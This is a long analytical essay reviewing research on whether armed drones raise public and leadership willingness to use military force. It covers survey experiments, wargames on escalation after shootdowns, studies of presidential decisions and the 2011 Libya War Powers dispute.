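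Experiments about terrorists may understate how much drones can increase public support for force. If most people already want to attack al Qaeda with any weapon available, drones can add little support. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that, in research on autonomous weapons, scenarios with "terrorist" targets may artificially raise approval.

### Do drones make people ignore the alternatives?

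Kaag and Kreps's idea of moral hazard implies that people will accept an attack they would otherwise reject as unnecessary, because someone else bears the harm. This is a stronger claim than that people like drones, and testing it requires a scenario in which the attack really is unnecessary.

Most experiments describe no alternative to military force. Aaron Hoffman and his colleagues showed that readers of such stories assume the government has already tried everything else, and that support for force drops when readers learn that diplomacy might work. Walsh and Schulzke built on this with a story about American forces helping Iraqi troops hold a strategically important bridge against militants. Depending on the version, the attack would come from drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. In half of the stories, the secretary of defence, who had to authorise the attack, called the decision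 easy because the alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were unlikely to work. In the other half, the secretary called it difficult because they were likely to work.

A promising alternative cut the odds of stronger support by about half for drone attacks, 55 percent for attacks with ground troops and 37 percent for attacks with crewed aircraft. If drones created a moral hazard, the alternative should hardly have mattered to people who read about them, since the drone attack put no American at risk. The study concludes that critics have overstated the danger, at least for the American public.

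The result is good evidence against the idea that drones make people indifferent to peaceful options, but weaker evidence against a mild moral hazard. Fewer than 400 people read about each weapon, so the true difference between drones and ground troops could be zero or fairly large. Under the theory, crewed aircraft should fall between drones and ground troops, but they came out lowest, so at least some of the variation is probably noise.

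A more serious limit is that a cabinet minister in the story admits that something other than force would probably work, which real ministers seldom do before ordering an attack. If Hoffman is right that people assume force is a last resort unless they hear otherwise, their restraint depends on a journalist or legislator telling them about the alternatives in time. That is easier before a large ground operation, which takes weeks of visible preparation, than before a drone strike.

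Shelby reached a more worrying conclusion in *Prone to Drone*, after a series of experiments that varied the amount and type of risk. People saw drones as less risky than ground forces and therefore supported force more, which Shelby takes to mean that drones make it easier to enter a conflict. This is compatible with the bridge experiment, which tested whether lower risk makes people stop caring about other options. Shelby tested whether lower risk raises support, and Walsh and Schulzke also found that it does, by a modest amount. A leader who wants to strike may need only that increase in support.

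### Do precise weapons make people care more about civilians?

Drones might also change how people react to the deaths of foreigners. Some critics fear that a public with no soldiers in danger will pay less attention to the war, including the civilians it kills. Walsh and Schulzke argue the reverse. They draw on psychological research on counterfactual thinking, or comparing what happened with what might have happened. Olympic silver medallists, for example, tend to be less satisfied than bronze medallists because they compare their result with winning gold, while bronze medallists compare theirs with winning no medal. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that a civilian death likewise looks worse when the government has promised a weapon that can avoid it.

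In an experiment in the summer of 2013, people read about a planned American attack on insurgent hideouts near homes in Pakistan. There were four versions. In the first, drones would attack with accurate missiles, and only 3 percent of those killed in similar strikes the year before had been civilians. The second gave the same figure for equally precise attacks by crewed aircraft. The other two described ordinary bombs dropped from a great height and put the civilian share at 35 or 50 percent. People gave their opinion of the plan, then gave it again after learning that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians. This outcome was the same in every version.

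Satisfaction fell by 0.63 on a five-point scale among those who had expected a precise drone strike, but hardly moved among those who had read about ordinary bombs. Those who had expected a drone strike also wanted to pay the victims' families more, about $30,000 on average, compared with roughly $27,000 to $28,000 in the ordinary-bomb groups. The researchers had told everyone that the average suggestion was $20,000. The United States has typically paid around $2,500.

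The fall in satisfaction is hard to interpret because people who read about drones had liked the plan much more to begin with, so their satisfaction had more room to drop. A public that is disappointed with drones may still prefer them to bombs. The comparison with crewed precision strikes is easier to interpret, since both groups expected equally few civilian deaths. People who read about crewed aircraft suggested about $3,700 less in compensation than those who read about drones, even though the story said the insurgents had no weapons that could reach the planes. The authors infer that even a remote risk to a pilot makes people slightly more forgiving of civilian deaths.

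A second experiment, on drone strikes in Yemen, varied how sure the attackers were that everyone they hit would be a combatant, whether the targeted group threatened the United States or only Yemen, and what the story said about international law. Doubt about who would die reduced support more than limiting the threat to Yemen did. Telling readers that the strikes would violate international law lowered support further, but telling them that the strikes might violate it had no consistent effect. That last result is awkward for campaigners, because lawyers disagree about many strikes outside war zones and news stories reflect that disagreement.

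Other researchers have found similar concern for civilians. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four experiments with representative samples in the United States and Britain. In all four, higher civilian death tolls moderately reduced support for force. So drones may remove one reason to oppose an attack, the risk to soldiers, while strengthening another, the harm to civilians. However, civilian deaths can reduce support only if people hear about them. A soldier's family will usually make sure the public hears of the death, but nobody in the attacking country has the same motive to publicise a death in a Pakistani village.

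### When the weather chooses the weapon

Random assignment does not fix one flaw in comparing drones with paratroopers. It makes the groups of readers alike, but the weapon can still change what they assume about the rest of the story. Readers may guess at the government's reasons for choosing it. Those who read about paratroopers may suppose that the government wants prisoners, that the operation will grow into a longer war, or that the planners are reckless. Any of these guesses could lower support, even among readers who gave no thought to soldiers' deaths.

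Researchers later repeated Walsh and Schulzke's design in three new experiments, but led participants to believe that weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. Participants therefore could not infer anything about the government's strategy from the weapon. Support for military action no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

This weakens the earlier explanation more than the earlier result. People in the original experiment probably did prefer the drone attack, but perhaps because of what they thought it implied about the mission. Walsh and Schulzke tried to rule out other explanations by asking about success and civilian deaths, on which the groups agreed, but did not ask how long people expected the operation to last or whether it seemed well planned.

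The replication is also ambiguous. People can complain that the government risked soldiers' lives for nothing if it could have used drones, but not if weather ruled drones out and sending soldiers was the only way to attack. Walsh and Schulzke mention the philosopher Bradley Strawser's argument that armed forces must not expose their soldiers to dangers that technology could spare them. If ordinary people feel the same, they do care about soldiers but object only to unnecessary risk. That would explain why the gap appeared in the original experiment and disappeared in the replication.

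If this reading is right, drones may make people more reluctant to send troops rather than much more willing to use force. A ground raid that looked brave in 1990 could look careless now. That would fit Harvey Sapolsky and Jeremy Shapiro's older argument that each war with fewer deaths raises what the public expects of the next one. Drones would then make it slightly easier to win public support for small strikes and harder to win it for ground wars, and could either increase or decrease the total amount of force that people accept.

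The original experiment comes closer to predicting how people will react to an announced strike, because governments choose their weapons for strategic reasons and the public draws conclusions from those choices. The replication is the better test of whether soldiers' safety alone makes people readier to support force, and it found no sign of such an effect.

### Italy, Poland and Germany

Nearly all of the early experiments were done with Americans, who have fought many wars since 1945 and remember Vietnam. In 2022 researchers used the Yemen story in a survey of 5,485 Europeans, with one sample each from Poland and Germany and two from Italy. They changed the story so that al Qaeda had tried to bomb an airliner from the reader's own country, which was now planning to respond. None of the three countries was using drones for such strikes at the time.

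They also tested the effect of the weapon separately from the effect of reassurance about soldiers. One group read about paratroopers and one read about drones, with no mention of risk. Another read about drones and was told that no military personnel would be in danger. People rated the attack, and how likely it was to kill their own country's soldiers, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Story | Support for the attack | Expected chance of own soldiers dying |
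|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with the reassurance | 4.06 | 3.46 |

The drone story cut expected deaths by more than a point, yet support rose by less than a quarter of a point. The reassurance cut expected deaths by another half point but left support almost unchanged. A randomly chosen person who read about drones would be more favourable to the attack than a randomly chosen person who read about paratroopers only about 53 times in 100, where chance alone would give 50. Poland accounted for most of the difference. The second Italian sample also showed some difference, but the German sample and the first Italian sample, which had too many young people, showed no significant difference.

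The researchers suggest that casualty sensitivity may be a mainly American trait, though to be sure they would need to repeat the experiment in the United States, again varying the weapon and the reassurance separately. Most people may also consider an al Qaeda bomb plot reason enough to use force, so that the danger to soldiers hardly affects their support. In either case, the Europeans' beliefs about risk changed far more than their support did, whereas the two should have moved together if casualty sensitivity were driving that support.

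Two more groups read the drone story and the reassurance, plus a warning. One group was warned that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and the other that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed terrorists. Both warnings lowered support by roughly twice as much as drones had raised it. In an earlier American experiment, Sarah Kreps found that the same two kinds of information lowered support.

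### Who is in charge of the strikes

*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* examines why French drone strikes in Africa seem to attract less criticism than American ones, even though both countries have used the same type of drone against the same threat there, with similar results that include civilian deaths. The article proposes that people judge a strike partly by its purpose and partly by whether the rules protecting civilians come from the attacking country alone or from several countries together. A tactical strike supports troops in a declared war zone, while a strategic strike serves as a tool of foreign policy, typically by killing a militant leader in a country such as Pakistan, where the attacker has declared no war.

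In a survey experiment in March 2021, people's judgments of strikes depended on both purpose and control, and outside control made strikes seem more legitimate. When several countries constrained a tactical strike, people could excuse the attacker altogether for civilian deaths. Even the appearance of outside control may be enough, according to the article. A government might therefore win its citizens' approval by having a committee of allies oversee its strikes, without reducing the harm. It would still be seeking their approval, but they could hardly check whether the oversight was real.

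It is uncertain how far the positions of outside organisations sway Americans. In the experiment where Walsh and Schulzke varied many features at once, opposition from NATO reduced support for an attack. But support also fell when the UN Security Council or human rights groups took any position, even one in favour of the attack.

### Strikes that few people hear about

In the experiments, drones increase public support for force slightly or not at all, and people still object to attacks that look unnecessary or likely to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke judge that drones could tip a closely divided public but could not by themselves cause a major change in how often the country fights.

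But much of the critics' worry was that people would pay little attention, and a war that people barely notice can go on without their approval. An experiment cannot test this, because it begins by making everybody read about the strike, which removes the inattention that worried the critics.

Experiments could miss a large difference in opposition. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40 percent of people would oppose a certain attack if they knew about it, whichever weapon the government used. An experiment that told participants about the attack would find that drones make no difference. Now suppose that news of a commando raid in which two soldiers die reaches 80 percent of the public, while news of a drone strike on the same target reaches 10 percent. Then 32 percent of the population would know about the raid and oppose it, but only 4 percent would know about the drone strike and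 oppose it. The government would face an eighth as much opposition to the drone strike, even though people's views were the same in both cases.

Nobody knows the real figures, but news coverage varies widely. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports that French strikes in Africa received 60 percent less media coverage than American ones, though the strikes were broadly similar. France's strikes might seem legitimate partly because fewer people were paying attention to them.

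Governments also control what information about strikes is available to report. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that their experiments give people a clear account of the target, the purpose and sometimes the odds of success, which citizens rarely have before a real strike. The CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command, which ran many American strikes, disclosed less than the Air Force. The Obama administration moved some operations from the CIA to the military, but the Joint Special Operations Command then took on more of them, and public oversight did not noticeably improve. Walsh and Schulzke think better information would be the easiest way to restrain the use of drones, since people object when they learn enough.

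Most of the experiments also ask for people's opinions only before the attack. The one about hideouts in Pakistan asked again afterwards, but about a single strike, and the deaths it reported were those of insurgents and civilians. Mueller found that support falls as a war goes on and more soldiers die. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all began with considerable support. Walsh and Schulzke reply that drone campaigns consist of scattered strikes, each something like a new decision, so initial opinion is the right thing to measure. That is reasonable for a single strike, but over a campaign of several hundred, a drone's main advantage may be that it never produces the losses that would have reduced support. Drones and paratroopers could then be equally popular at first but differ widely in support later, and a survey about a planned attack would miss the difference.

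## Do leaders use force more often when they have drones?

Critics of drones worry about public opinion mainly because it might allow leaders to use force more often. A president who expects little opposition at home to a drone strike should be readier to order one than to send pilots or commandos. The American record seems to support this, since drone strikes became far more frequent from one presidency to the next. But as Ord argued, a drone strike may only replace a bombing or raid that the government would have ordered anyway.

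### The American strike count

In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, the political scientists Macdonald and Schneider put the number of American drone strikes at around 50 under George W. Bush and more than 500 under Barack Obama in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Each president served eight years, so the pace rose about tenfold. Macdonald and Schneider wrote in March 2017, a few weeks into Donald Trump's first term, when there had already been reports of 25 strikes in Yemen in a single day.

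These figures leave out most of the strikes. The same essay mentions another 1,300 in Afghanistan after 2015, and Martin's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* gives a total of more than 6,700 by January 2020. The larger total presumably includes many attacks in support of troops who were already fighting, which are weak evidence of whether a president was more willing to start new military action. Strikes outside war zones are a better measure, but they were shrouded in secrecy, so outsiders had to piece the numbers together from news reports. According to The Fulcrum, monitors recorded a dramatic rise in deadly American operations in Trump's second term, even before the 2026 war with Iran. That rise covers military operations in general, so it can't simply be treated as a continuation of the drone count.

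Part of the growth in strikes under Obama had little to do with politics. Macdonald and Schneider attribute some of it to the greater supply and quality of drones, and Bush could not have ordered 500 strikes in his first term with the few armed drones the country then had. But supply does not explain why strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010 and had nearly stopped by 2016, when the United States had more drones than ever.

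Even a complete count of drone strikes would not show what a government would have done without drones. Suppose a government without drones would have ordered 30 bombing missions and 10 commando raids in a year. With drones, it orders 60 drone strikes, 10 bombing missions and no raids. The total number of attacks has risen from 40 to 70, so half of the drone strikes replaced bombing missions or raids. To work this out for a real country, a researcher would need the equivalent of that 40, which nobody can observe. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of force, since a raid by dozens of soldiers and a single missile each count as one.

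The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interviewed former senior officials, mainly from the Obama administration, for *Behind The Magical Thinking* (2018). The officials valued drones for giving them options where they otherwise had none, or none they found acceptable. This suggests that at least some strikes added to the use of force rather than replacing crewed missions. CNAS warns that live video could also draw officials into situations that might not have merited American involvement. Obama's officials insisted that senior people review strikes because they worried that drones could lower the threshold for using force, but CNAS points out that this safeguard depended on people who would eventually leave.

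This is some of the most direct evidence for the critics' view, and it comes from people who had reason to defend the programme. It does not show how many of the 500 strikes happened only because drones were available.

### Cautious presidents and unpopular ones

If leaders like drones because drones avoid risk, the most risk-averse leaders should use them most. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017), Macdonald and Schneider tested this on Bush and Obama during the war in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2013. They used operational code analysis, which infers a leader's beliefs from the verbs in his statements, such as how often he speaks of threatening, promising or punishing. They found that the two presidents saw the risks of crewed and unmanned weapons differently, and that Bush's attitude to risk shifted with circumstances while Obama's stayed constant.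 In their essay on Trump, they say that Obama was risk-averse and that this led him to rely heavily on drones.

Obama and Trump are the only two presidents in the comparison, and Obama took office just as drones were becoming plentiful, so it is hard to separate the effect of his temperament from that of the supply of aircraft. Obama, though cautious, also ordered the raid on bin Laden's house. Trump, whom Macdonald and Schneider judged more willing to take risks, did not use drones less. In January 2017 he approved a Navy SEAL raid in Yemen in which William Owens became the first American to die in combat under his presidency. A few weeks later he sent both crewed aircraft and drones to strike there. Cautious presidents may therefore use drones in place of riskier missions, while bolder ones may use both.

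In their 2023 conference paper *Fighting in the War Room*, Chávez and Gannon examined many more decisions. They argue that presidents in political trouble push their generals towards high-tech force because it exposes fewer Americans to danger, gives the White House more control, and makes it easier to manage what the public sees. Their example is Obama's withdrawal from Iraq. As the 2012 election approached, the White House turned down a plan to leave 20,000 to 24,000 troops behind, and then several smaller ones. When the figure reached 8,000, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in a rare memo that the mission could not succeed. During the same period, Obama was expanding the CIA's drone campaign.

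To test the argument, they took about 250 American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and recorded which of six means each one used: ground troops, paramilitary forces, close air support, bombing, cruise missiles or drones. They ranked these by the danger to Americans, from ground troops (highest) to drones (lowest), and compared the means used in each operation with the president's disapproval rating a month earlier. Their models control for fixed differences between presidents, so the result reflects changes in each president's popularity rather than a contrast between, for example, Bush and Obama.

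Higher disapproval went with safer force in all nine versions of the model. The coefficients come from an ordered probit, a model for outcomes that can be ranked but have no natural scale, and range from −0.023 to −0.068 for each percentage point of disapproval. Suppose an operation has an even chance of exceeding a certain level of risk when disapproval is 44 percent, the average in the data. If disapproval were one standard deviation higher, at 59 percent, the simplest version implies that this chance would fall to about 33 percent, because a coefficient of −0.030 times 15 points is a shift of −0.45 standard deviations on the model's underlying scale. The other versions put the chance between about 15 and 37 percent. These are large effects, but their size depends heavily on the choice of model.

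One result fits Chávez and Gannon's theory less well. Presidents used riskier force when there had been more American casualties, though leaders anxious about deaths should have done the opposite. Chávez and Gannon suggest that the military was replacing losses in places where troops were already fighting. Their data also leave out CIA strikes and combine drones with other safe weapons, some of which came first. In 1998, for example, Bill Clinton used cruise missiles against al Qaeda, though he had told a senior officer that "ninja guys in black suits" would frighten the group more. The paper is therefore better evidence that presidents choose safe weapons when they are unpopular than that drones changed their behaviour. Because it covers only operations that took place, it cannot show whether unpopular presidents ordered more of them.

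The finding also complicates the idea that drones free leaders from caring what citizens think. These presidents seem to have cared most about safety when voters were unhappy with them. They still needed public approval, and a safer weapon let them fight without losing more of it.

### More operations, less escalation

Erik Lin-Greenberg is a political scientist who has served as a US Air Force officer. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), he argues that drones make military operations more frequent but less likely to escalate, or grow in intensity, targets or area. Leaders launch more missions because no crew is at risk, and the intelligence that drones collect helps them choose targets more carefully. An enemy is more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft, but the country that loses the drone is less inclined to retaliate.

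He tested the first part of the theory on 78 officers at two US Air Force colleges. They read that a rival state was developing chemical weapons and that the United States planned to attack the production plant. The mission had a moderate chance of success, and there was an even chance that the enemy would attack the American force. The versions differed only in who or what would carry out the mission.

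| Force in the plan | Officers who read it | Would advise launching |
|---|---|---|
| Special operations troops | 25 | 8% |
| Crewed bombers | 26 | 31% |
| Drones | 27 | 63% |

With so few officers, the true share who would launch the mission could be anywhere from about 42 to 80 percent with drones and from about 15 to 52 percent with bombers. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces when they explained their answer. Yet more than a third of the group would not have launched the mission. Some doubted that a drone could destroy the plant, and one officer feared that a failed attack might provoke the use of the weapons it was meant to stop. Members of the public who read the same story showed no clear preference for drones, but a larger group did when Lin-Greenberg asked whether they approved of the mission.

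Officers advise on missions but do not usually decide whether to attack another country, so the survey shows what advice a president might get from his planners. A president is in a different position when 63 percent of them support a mission than when 31 percent do, regardless of what voters think.

Lin-Greenberg also cites the real case of Iran, which had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could fly reconnaissance missions but rarely sent them into Pakistan. After building up a drone fleet, it sent drones over the border several times in 2017, until Pakistani fighters shot one down in June. He says only that the drones "may have enabled" the flights, and Iran's interest in Pakistan could have grown for other reasons.

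In 2017, the year before he surveyed the officers, he ran a wargame, an exercise in which people work through an imagined crisis. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams of American planners. Each team had to plan a reconnaissance flight along a hostile border using a Predator drone, a crewed aircraft with similar cameras, or both. Six teams sent only the drone. The seventh sent both because its members thought the enemy was less likely to fire on a plane with people inside. The teams' choices show that drones replace crewed aircraft when both can do the job, but not whether drones lead to more flights, since every team had to plan one.

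### When somebody shoots a drone down

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and halted Russian tourism to Turkey.

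The two incidents make a good comparison because they involved the same countries and the same dispute. However, a jet costs far more than most drones, and Turkey had already fired once before the second incident, which may have made Russia less patient. The pilot's death was probably also why Russia could not simply deny the loss.

Wargames can hold these other factors constant. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes another round of the same game, in which an invented country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian territory. Some teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator. The others read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that its four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

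| Aircraft lost | Teams | Recommended military strikes | Recommended a mission to recover wreckage or remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator drone | 4 | 0 | 1, only "if easy" |
| Crewed MC-12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of the crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The teams that lost drones still proposed diplomatic protests, threats and a show of force. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which would have put pilots back within range of the same missiles.

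If the kind of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. A split this clean can be reasonable evidence even with only seven teams, though the random assignment was not quite complete because one team consisted of people who had turned up without registering. The bigger limitation is that escalation depends on what both sides do, and the game recorded only American decisions, with no response from Katunia.

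In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived. The pilot died in some versions of the scenario, and in others the enemy captured him or the Americans rescued him. Officers chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited air strike. They seem to see an attack on a crewed aircraft as an attack on people, whether or not anyone dies.

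Governments have often reacted in the same way. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even after its rivals displayed the wreckage. When North Korea shot down a crewed reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 Americans, Washington mobilised a large force. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

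### Does the restraint hold elsewhere?

In 2016, CNAS surveyed 656 people with an interest in national security for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. Nearly half had served in the military, and almost as many had worked with drones. Half of the respondents read about a territorial dispute involving drones, and the other half read about one involving crewed aircraft. Respondents were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into disputed airspace, and more willing to shoot down the other side's aircraft if it was a drone. They were less willing to retaliate when their own country lost a drone. American members of the public followed the same pattern, with 64 percent willing to retaliate for the loss of a crewed aircraft and 23 percent for the loss of a drone.

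A sample of Indians also preferred to send drones. They were slightly more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and slightly less willing to retaliate for the loss of a drone, but neither difference was statistically significant. CNAS suggests that years of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians more accustomed to border incidents. If so, restraint may be weakest between neighbours with a long-running quarrel, where drones are most likely to stray and escalation would be most dangerous. The sample was small and came from a website for paid tasks, so the result points to a possible risk but doesn't establish how Indians in general would respond.

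Lin-Greenberg extended the argument in his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, which combines experiments with case studies and archival research. About 100 countries now have military drones. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he thinks drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, especially in crises short of war, but that the resulting clashes have mostly stayed small. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down drones that Russia flew into their territory, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. He also suggests that if the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 had been a drone, the two governments would very likely have ignored the incident and held their planned summit.

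Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war, and he accepts that a leader who sees them as low-risk may start more confrontations. In 2018, according to ExecutiveGov, researchers at the Dutch peace organisation PAX argued that drones lower the threshold for force on both sides, because one government is more willing to send a drone and the other is more willing to shoot at it. Lin-Greenberg largely agrees about the threshold but disagrees about the consequences.

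Most of his evidence concerns governments that have lost a drone, so it is less useful for predicting how a government responds when a drone kills its people. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq in January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* also points to conflicts in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, in which drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive part. These conflicts show that drones do not keep a war small once the governments fighting it want to win.

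Less escalation is good for peace but not obviously for democratic control, because a government that can deny losing a drone can send another the next week and continue an operation its citizens have never discussed.

### Comparing countries

A better test would compare how often countries use force after they acquire drones with how often similar countries without drones do. Few people have tried this. *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung 2024), a master's thesis, compares small states with and without combat drones, using data on crises and conflicts from 2000 to 2020. Hung reasoned that drones could either deter a small state's enemies, so that it faces fewer conflicts, or embolden it to start more. She found no direct link between having drones and the number of conflicts.

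The result counts against any large, uniform effect on small states, but both effects could be real and cancel out. The thesis also leaves out the great powers. Its data on crises between states poorly capture strikes on militants, which make up most of the American cases. Such data also would not easily capture a government that joins someone else's war by sending equipment. Lawfare argues that drones make outside intervention politically easier, and notes that China has given drones to Myanmar's junta while hesitating to commit troops.

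Drones could also make some uses of force unnecessary. *Cheap fights, credible threats*, which draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers, argues that drones make threats more believable because a government can keep using drones for a long time. If a threat works, the government does not have to carry it out. Other researchers quoted in R&D World thought cheap, constant surveillance might reassure rivals along a disputed border that neither was about to seize land.

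Any comparison of this kind also has to account for why countries buy drones. In *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that security threats such as terrorism, along with the type of government, helped explain which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. A country that faces more terrorism will probably use more force whether it has drones or not.

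### Because they work, or because the enemy changed

Leaders might use drones simply because they are effective. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022) compared terrorism before and after in all 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2001 and 2019, controlling for factors such as civil war, income and terrorism in neighbouring countries. Obtaining armed drones was associated with about six fewer attacks (35 percent) and 31 fewer deaths (75 percent) a year, according to their summary for the MIT Center for International Studies. If a weapon saves that many lives, a government would want it even if its citizens did not mind military casualties.

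Studies of Pakistan disagree about whether drone strikes reduce attacks by militants. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* found that the American drone programme reduced insurgent attacks in the affected area by nine to thirteen a month, from about 21. Mahmood and a co-author, who used changes in the wind to isolate the effect of the strikes, concluded that the strikes were responsible for 16 percent of all terrorist attacks in the country. The findings may differ partly because the first study measured violence in the area under the drones and the second measured terrorism across Pakistan.

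Leaders' reasons for using drones depend more on what they believed at the time than on who is right about how well drones work. The CNAS interviews suggest that demand, rather than effectiveness or suitability, often determined where the Obama administration sent its drones, and that officials' biggest frustration was having too few. *Hamstrung*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that the American bias towards high technology has sometimes defeated the purpose of a mission that needed troops among the population. Effectiveness may well be one reason for using drones, but it doesn't depend on a president's popularity, so it does not explain why presidents chose safer weapons when their approval fell.

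The threat also changed. Al Qaeda's Yemeni and Saudi branches merged in January 2009, the month Obama took office, and the new group tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit that December. Any president would probably have ordered more strikes in Yemen after that. But the new threat does not fully explain the choice of weapon. If Rudolf is right that Washington would hardly have sent teams after its targets there, that choice also determined whether the United States attacked at all.

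Presidents used small amounts of force on their own authority long before they had drones. Hulme (2025), in *War and Responsibility*, argues that they avoid starting a full-scale war without political backing because they fear taking the blame alone if it goes badly. On that theory, presidents can order any limited and fairly safe operation on their own, and drones only give them another way to do so. Payne, in *War on the Ballot*, expects drones to matter less in elections than ground troops but notes that ethical or legal scandals can still produce damaging headlines.

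Leaders also don't need drones to use force freely. Opinión Global's *Why We Should Fight* recounts that American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026, and that Trump went to war with Iran in late February without consulting Congress. Drones may have contributed to these operations, but neither was the kind of drone campaign the critics had in mind.

### Which step has the best support

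The critics' best-supported claim is that leaders see less political danger in using drones. The interviews, the officers' answers and the behaviour of unpopular presidents all support it, using quite different methods. But this evidence concerns only what leaders expect. A president may overestimate how much voters would mind losing a few soldiers, and the experiments on public opinion suggest that many voters mind less than politicians assume.

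There is moderate evidence that having drones leads governments to carry out more small operations, such as border flights and single strikes in countries where they would not send troops. Nobody has shown how many of these operations would have happened without drones. There is very little evidence that drones make governments start more wars, and the one comparison across small states found no such effect.

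## Have drones let presidents fight without the legislature?

Government lawyers in the United States have twice told Congress that a president could keep attacking people abroad without its approval, partly because those people had little chance of hurting an American. They argued this in 2011 about Libya, where drones carried out some of the strikes. They argued it again in November 2025 about attacks on boats that the government accused of carrying drugs, where drones carried out most of the strikes. Both arguments depended on the word "hostilities," which the War Powers Resolution of 1973 does not define.

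### How the 60-day limit works

Congress passed the Resolution over President Nixon's veto, after he had bombed Cambodia without its approval. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending the armed forces, without authorisation, into "hostilities" or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, and this report starts the 60-day clock. If Congress has not authorised the operation within those 60 days, the president has at most 30 more days to withdraw safely. The president must therefore stop if Congress does nothing, when normally he could carry on.

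Congress also gave itself a way to end an operation sooner by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*, and most lawyers now doubt that a concurrent resolution can bind a president. Congress then created a faster procedure for passing joint resolutions, but the president can veto those. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators siding with the president can keep a war going. The automatic limit is therefore the strongest part of the law, but it applies only while there are "hostilities".

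The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, describes two rival meanings in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. The House committee that drafted the law chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict", and meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. In 1975 the State Department offered a narrower meaning, a situation in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". The committee's meaning covers a drone strike on a lorry whose driver never knew the drone was there, but the State Department's arguably doesn't, because an exchange of fire requires both sides to shoot.

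Presidents have claimed Congress's consent for most American drone strikes. On 14 September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks three days earlier, and every president since has read that law as also covering al Qaeda's allies in other countries. Presidents relied on it for strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. This consent was weak, because it rested on a single vote held before an armed drone had ever fired at anyone, but it did come from Congress. The law did not cover the Libya campaign or the strikes on drug boats.

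### Libya, 2011

The United States and its allies began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, under a UN Security Council resolution to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. President Obama reported the operation to Congress two days later, so the 60 days ended on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command, and the Americans were mostly refuelling allied aircraft and gathering intelligence. But American aircraft were still attacking air defences, and Predator drones were firing at ground targets.

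The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel normally settles legal questions inside the government. In April it advised that Obama could begin the operation without congressional approval because it was not a "war" in the constitutional sense, a term the office reserved for long and substantial engagements that typically expose American troops to significant risk. When the deadline came, though, the office thought the 60-day limit applied. Obama sided with other lawyers who thought it did not, including Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who defended that view before the Senate in June.

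Koh called "hostilities" an ambiguous standard and argued that Libya fell below it because four things were limited:

- the mission, in which Americans supported a NATO operation with UN backing
- the danger to American forces, who had no troops on the ground
- the risk of escalation, again because there were no ground troops
- the means, which came down to suppressing air defences and to limited Predator strikes

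Drones helped with the second and fourth of these but had nothing to do with the first. They were not the only reason for the low risk, since Gaddafi's forces also posed little threat to crewed aircraft. The one American jet lost in the campaign crashed in March after a mechanical failure, and both crew members survived.

Congress disliked the argument but did little about it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, with votes from both parties, approved a text stating that the American role in Libya, including the drone strikes, amounted to hostilities. The Republican Speaker of the House warned Obama that he was about to break the law. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation and 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. The bombing went on until Gaddafi's death in October.

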